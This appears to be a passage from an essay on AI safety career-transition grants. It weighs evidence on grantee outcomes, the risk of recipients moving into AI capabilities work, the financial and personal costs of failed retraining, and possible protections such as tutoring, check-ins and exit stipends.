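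In 2023 an EA Forum reader asked what fraction of the LTFF's upskilling recipients were doing useful work several years later. A fund manager replied that the fund had published nothing on this. The manager said informal internal checks suggested that the grants often sped up recipients' progress, and hoped to have more to share within a few months. In 2024 one of the managers wrote that the fund had commissioned some evaluation work but was unhappy with the results.

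The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a fund manager explained why the team was leaving and where the remaining money would go, but gave no results for upskilling grants. There appears to have been no public evaluation of these grants since the 2023 exchange.

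Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, assessed the LTFF as a grantmaker in 2023 and decided to rely on the fund when making recommendations. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says this judgement doesn't carry over to the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a different team. The new fund has promised quarterly reports that include impact assessment, with the first due by the end of 2026.

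*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is an outside review of 23 individual grants of various kinds, based on web searches for their results. Sempere judged that 11 had done as well as expected or better and six had done worse. He found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. He had no comparison group, and he later learned that some grantees whose work he couldn't find had produced something.

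Sempere also noticed that grantees did better when they had already done the kind of work they were applying to do. BlueDot's preference for applicants who are already moving into the field probably raises its success rate, but these applicants are also more likely to succeed without a grant. A funder who picks candidates with lower odds of success will see more failures but may make more difference.

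### Recipients who end up advancing AI

Some people who learn about AI through safety programmes go on to make AI systems more capable, which may leave less time to make them safe. A reader raised this worry in a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Another replied that, in a survey of MATS alumni, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities. Someone from MATS later said its longer-term career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities.

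The ratio of eight to one is less reassuring than the survey, though the two may differ because of how MATS collected the data. Alumni who have left safety work may also be less willing to answer a survey from a safety programme. If the ratio is right, the harm outweighs the good only if the average capabilities worker does more than eight times as much harm as the average safety worker does good. The person from MATS thought one new safety researcher might offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, because so few people work on safety. That is a guess, and it assumes that work counted as safety does not speed up AI development. Another reader worried that it might, since methods that make today's models more reliable can also make them more useful to the companies that sell them.

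A former grant recipient who joins an AI company's capabilities team adds little to its progress if the company has plenty of strong applicants, because it would otherwise have hired somebody almost as good. Bergal similarly expects new programmes to speed up AI only slightly, because the industry now attracts so much money and talent without them.

These figures cover MATS alumni, and nobody has published the equivalent for CDTF. The risk also differs between applicants. Six months of machine learning study could make a physicist employable at an AI company for the first time, whereas a senior engineer leaving such a company already has those skills and, at least for a while, stops using them for capabilities work.

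## What happens to people who retrain and find no job?

When a grant doesn't lead to a job, the funder loses money, but the recipient may also lose savings, a year or more of a career, and the confidence to apply for the next job. People on LessWrong argued about this risk before Open Philanthropy changed its name. After one person wrote that grantmakers should simply give money to talented young researchers, Mathieu Putz, who then worked on the capacity-building team, pointed readers to CDTF. A critic of Open Philanthropy replied that nobody should quit a job for a promise of one year's funding from it.

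### Can a recipient count on a second year?

The critic argued that a career change usually takes longer than a year, and that Open Philanthropy might renew a grant only if the recipient's work suited its reputation and its donors' politics. The critic therefore advised people to negotiate for two or three years of funding, or to find another funder for the extra time, and to discount any assurance from staff about future grants.

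Putz, who has since left the funder, answered that CDTF grants are one-off by default, and that most recipients seem to know this, since most don't reapply. When the programme paid for independent research, staff sometimes told the recipient that a renewal was unlikely. Most grants lasted less than a year, with doctorates the main exception. He guessed that most recipients could find a paid position in under a year, but he gave no figures, and the funder has published none. Even if he is right, those positions could be outside AI safety, so we don't know how many recipients stayed in the field.

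Someone who knows that the money stops after six months won't be surprised by a refused renewal, but they need a job by then. The critic added that few organisations doing good work had the money to hire, though this might change within a year or two. Coefficient Giving also funds many of the possible employers, so if it stops supporting a type of work, people who trained for that work may find that the jobs have gone too.

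This risk varies with the work. The critic said that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from research on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, and that it seemed to avoid any policy work even slightly right of centre. The critic admitted to speculating about the funder's wider motives, and Buck Shlegeris disputed a guess that Redwood Research could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. Good Ventures later reopened funding for work on the moral status of AI systems and agreed to consider more right-of-centre AI policy projects case by case. The risk is therefore small for a recipient who is learning to test language models and larger for one who plans a career in a politically contested area.

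The critic's suggestion of a second funder is now harder to carry out, because the LTFF has closed and Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot. A BlueDot grant may still help, but it is not a very independent source of support.

### Three earlier attempts

The best accounts of retraining come from people who had other sources of money. In 2017 a web developer left work and studied machine learning for about a year, apparently living on savings. The developer followed a curriculum that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had described on an 80,000 Hours podcast, and had discussed the plan with several people, including an 80,000 Hours adviser. None of the AI safety organisations the developer applied to made an offer. By then the developer was too burnt out to interview even for ordinary machine learning jobs, and went back to web development.

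When asked later for lessons, the developer recommended applying for funding early, finding other people to study with, and setting a firm date, less than four to six months away, to return to paid work unless somebody is excited about the progress by then. The developer also recommended using some of the free time for something unrelated, and had gained most from taking up dance.

A software developer in southern Japan gave up in 2020 after trying for four years to become an alignment researcher. He supported himself with part-time work for some of that time, and Paul Christiano, an established alignment researcher, paid for nine months of it in 2019 and early 2020. When that money ended, the LTFF and another fund turned him down. He had been living on $5,000 a month, which also had to cover his social insurance and savings for gaps between grants.

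He thought his biggest mistake was trying to produce research and get hired from the start, when he knew too little machine learning. He jumped between topics without building up experience in any of them, and a single job application could take him a week. He wished a patient mentor had met him for a weekly video call and told him to spend a year or two on the basics. A reader suggested that people in this position work as machine learning engineers elsewhere for a year or two and then join a safety team. He agreed, and couldn't remember why he had dismissed the idea.

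*Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* is a more favourable account by a software engineer with three and a half years' experience and almost no background in machine learning. The LTFF paid 75% of the engineer's previous salary, plus a budget for tutoring and computing. Before starting, the engineer showed the plan to people at the labs they hoped to join and to AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers. Their feedback led the engineer to drop a lot of unnecessary mathematics, and tutors taught the rest. The engineer had also left some time unassigned, and used it to switch from reinforcement learning to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The engineer worked about 20 hours a week instead of the planned 25, and after five months had a place at MATS.

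The engineer had paid teachers, a group to take a course with, an end date, and room to change the plan. The other two had little of this, although the web developer had also taken advice at the start, so advice alone was not enough. With only three people, who tried in different years, we can't tell which differences mattered most. The engineer also didn't have a job yet when writing, and the backup plan was another grant.

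### Experienced applicants in 2026

More recent accounts come mostly from people who already had long careers. Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, described six months of trying to move into the field from freelance web design. Marais led the redesign of one AI safety organisation's events page and rebuilt another's entire website, both unpaid, while taking a course, attending events and seeking career advice. Marais's income came from commercial projects. By June, Marais had promising leads but no confirmed paid work, even though advisers repeatedly said the field needed these skills.

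Readers reported similar trouble. One had been unemployed for 15 months and had spent more than six of them looking for a high-impact operations job. Another asked whether the field selects people who can withstand a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most, and mentioned a mentor who was leaving because of family obligations. Marais thought some selection of this kind might be appropriate in a field that depends on a small pool of donors. That may be right if the jobs themselves are insecure, but a person's savings are a very weak indicator of how well they would run an organisation.

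A 2026 interview study on the EA Forum found the same problem among professionals from technology, law, government and other fields. The study drew on 18 interviews with people trying to enter AI safety and seven with organisation leaders and recruiters. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience, called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. At least three of those trying to enter had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Three had won a transition grant or a paid fellowship, but one person who got into the field described such grants as opaque to outsiders.

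Seven applicants eventually could no longer justify the effort. Five worked on their own projects, such as consultancies, which may prove useful but don't necessarily provide an income. Most of the applicants reached the interviewers through an earlier article about hiring problems, so the sample probably contains too many frustrated people. The study also didn't separate those who had succeeded from those still trying, so its numbers can't be used as a failure rate.

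### What a failed attempt costs

Suppose an engineer who earns $10,000 a month takes a six-month grant at 75% of salary. The pay cut costs the engineer $15,000. Six months of job hunting without any income would then cost another $60,000. The job search can therefore cost much more than the pay cut, and CDTF recipients face it without any promise of further support.

Someone who has been away for a year may also return to their old profession at a lower level, although none of these accounts measures that loss. There is clearer evidence of exhaustion, since the web developer was too tired to use the new skills and several of the 2026 applicants stopped trying. The critic on LessWrong thought financial pressure also harms the field, because people under it tend to end up working for the big companies making AI more capable.

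Advisers at 80,000 Hours gave the most encouraging answer, to an applicant discouraged by the shortage of mentors and jobs. They accepted that some people who try technical safety work won't get a job in it, but recommended trying because the skills are valuable elsewhere. Someone who knows machine learning can advise policymakers, move into information security, or work as an engineer and donate part of the salary. They also preferred the ordinary routes through academia or software engineering, which leave a person with a good alternative.

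This is persuasive for people who learn machine learning while working as engineers or taking a recognised degree, but less so for those who study alone. The web developer and the researcher in Japan both went back to software jobs, which they got mainly because of skills they had before retraining. The researcher worried about forgetting his machine learning for the third time. A management consultant who spends three months exploring AI safety may have nothing new to show another employer. The job market may also change while someone is away. A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* warned people who planned to live on savings that AI could make it harder to get hired again.

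Some of the successful people in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* kept the option of returning to their studies. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate before joining MATS, and Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, took a semester off college for an internship at Redwood Research. Employees who can get unpaid leave have the same protection, at no cost to the funder.

### What would protect recipients

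Better teaching would help people like the physicist in Coefficient Giving's example, who plans to study independently. In *How to upskill in AI Safety after AGISF*, ojorgensen ranked the ways to continue after an introductory course. Studying in person with a mentor came first, then online with a mentor, then in a group without one, whether in person or online. Studying alone came far behind. The ranking was only an impression from someone who had not taken the main mentored programmes, but it fits the three earlier cases.

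Experienced safety researchers have little time to mentor, but a tutor in mathematics or programming doesn't need experience in safety research. Two hours a week at $75 an hour would cost $3,900 over six months, about a tenth of a $40,000 grant. For almost nothing, the funder could also introduce recipients to others who start around the same time. Neither tutoring nor introductions would provide the reference from a trusted researcher that employers want.

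Regular check-ins would help people who drift from topic to topic, as the researcher in Japan did. BlueDot already requires them for its transition grants. A half-hour call every two weeks for six months takes 6.5 hours of staff time per recipient, or 650 hours for 100 recipients, which is roughly a third of a working year. Coefficient Giving could reserve the calls for people without a supervisor, since doctoral students and interns already have one. The calls would help little if the staff member couldn't tell when a technical plan was going wrong.

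Another common suggestion is to save more first. The same commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommended saving enough to cover at least six months of living costs beyond the planned period, and preferably a year. For someone who wants to quit and work unpaid, they suggested three years of savings, including a year to find new income. People without that much could start in the evenings. Six hours a week for six months is 156 hours, or nearly eight weeks at the pace of the engineer with the LTFF grant.

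This is sensible advice for an individual, and giving it costs the funder nothing. But making it a condition of a grant would be a mistake, because it would exclude parents with mortgages and favour people who could have paid for the move themselves. Another reader had seen people pressured into leaving jobs or degrees to prove their commitment, when leaving would have put their families in financial trouble. A funder could at least tell applicants that keeping a job for now won't count against them.

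Longer grants would mainly help independent researchers whose work takes time to produce results. In the LessWrong discussion that led to the exchange about CDTF, one participant proposed at least two years for initial exploration, with few required outputs and an experienced researcher to judge the person's progress. A former MATS fellow agreed that this different kind of programme would be great to run, having said earlier that relatively little seemed to have come of the grants many fellows received after MATS. But at $40,000 for six months, a two-year grant costs $160,000, so the same budget supports a quarter as many people. A longer grant may also keep someone in unsuitable work for longer. The web developer's advice to set a deadline of a few months is better for someone who wants to get hired.

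Extending only the promising grants would be cheaper, provided that recipients know early enough whether theirs will be extended. *Uncommon career advice*, by the person who shut down AI Safety Support, compares a refused renewal to being fired by a manager you have never met. The writer had lost sleep waiting for funding decisions, and closed the organisation partly to avoid applying again. Most of the complaints concern the LTFF, but the proposed remedy, a firm date for each decision, would suit any funder. The writer thinks it is worse to get an answer in 35 days when promised one in 30 than to get it in 85 days when expecting 90. For CDTF, this could mean deciding on any extension two months before the money runs out.

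A guaranteed stipend for those who find no job would help experienced people with families most, because it covers the job search, when their losses are largest. If the funder promised three more months at the same rate as the grant, it would pay each unsuccessful recipient $20,000. If 30% of recipients needed it, the guarantee would cost an average of $6,000 per grant. The funder could then offer it to six people for $36,000, which is less than the $40,000 needed to extend one grant by six months. The 30% is a made-up figure, and at 60% the cost would double to $12,000 per grant.

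Some recipients might search less hard for a job if they knew the stipend was coming. The funder could limit this by paying monthly, stopping when the person finds work, and asking for evidence of applications, including applications outside AI safety. The funder would have to put the promise in the grant agreement, because a parent deciding whether to resign can't rely on an informal one. The critic on LessWrong advised people to discount any assurance of an "exit grant" from Open Philanthropy's staff.
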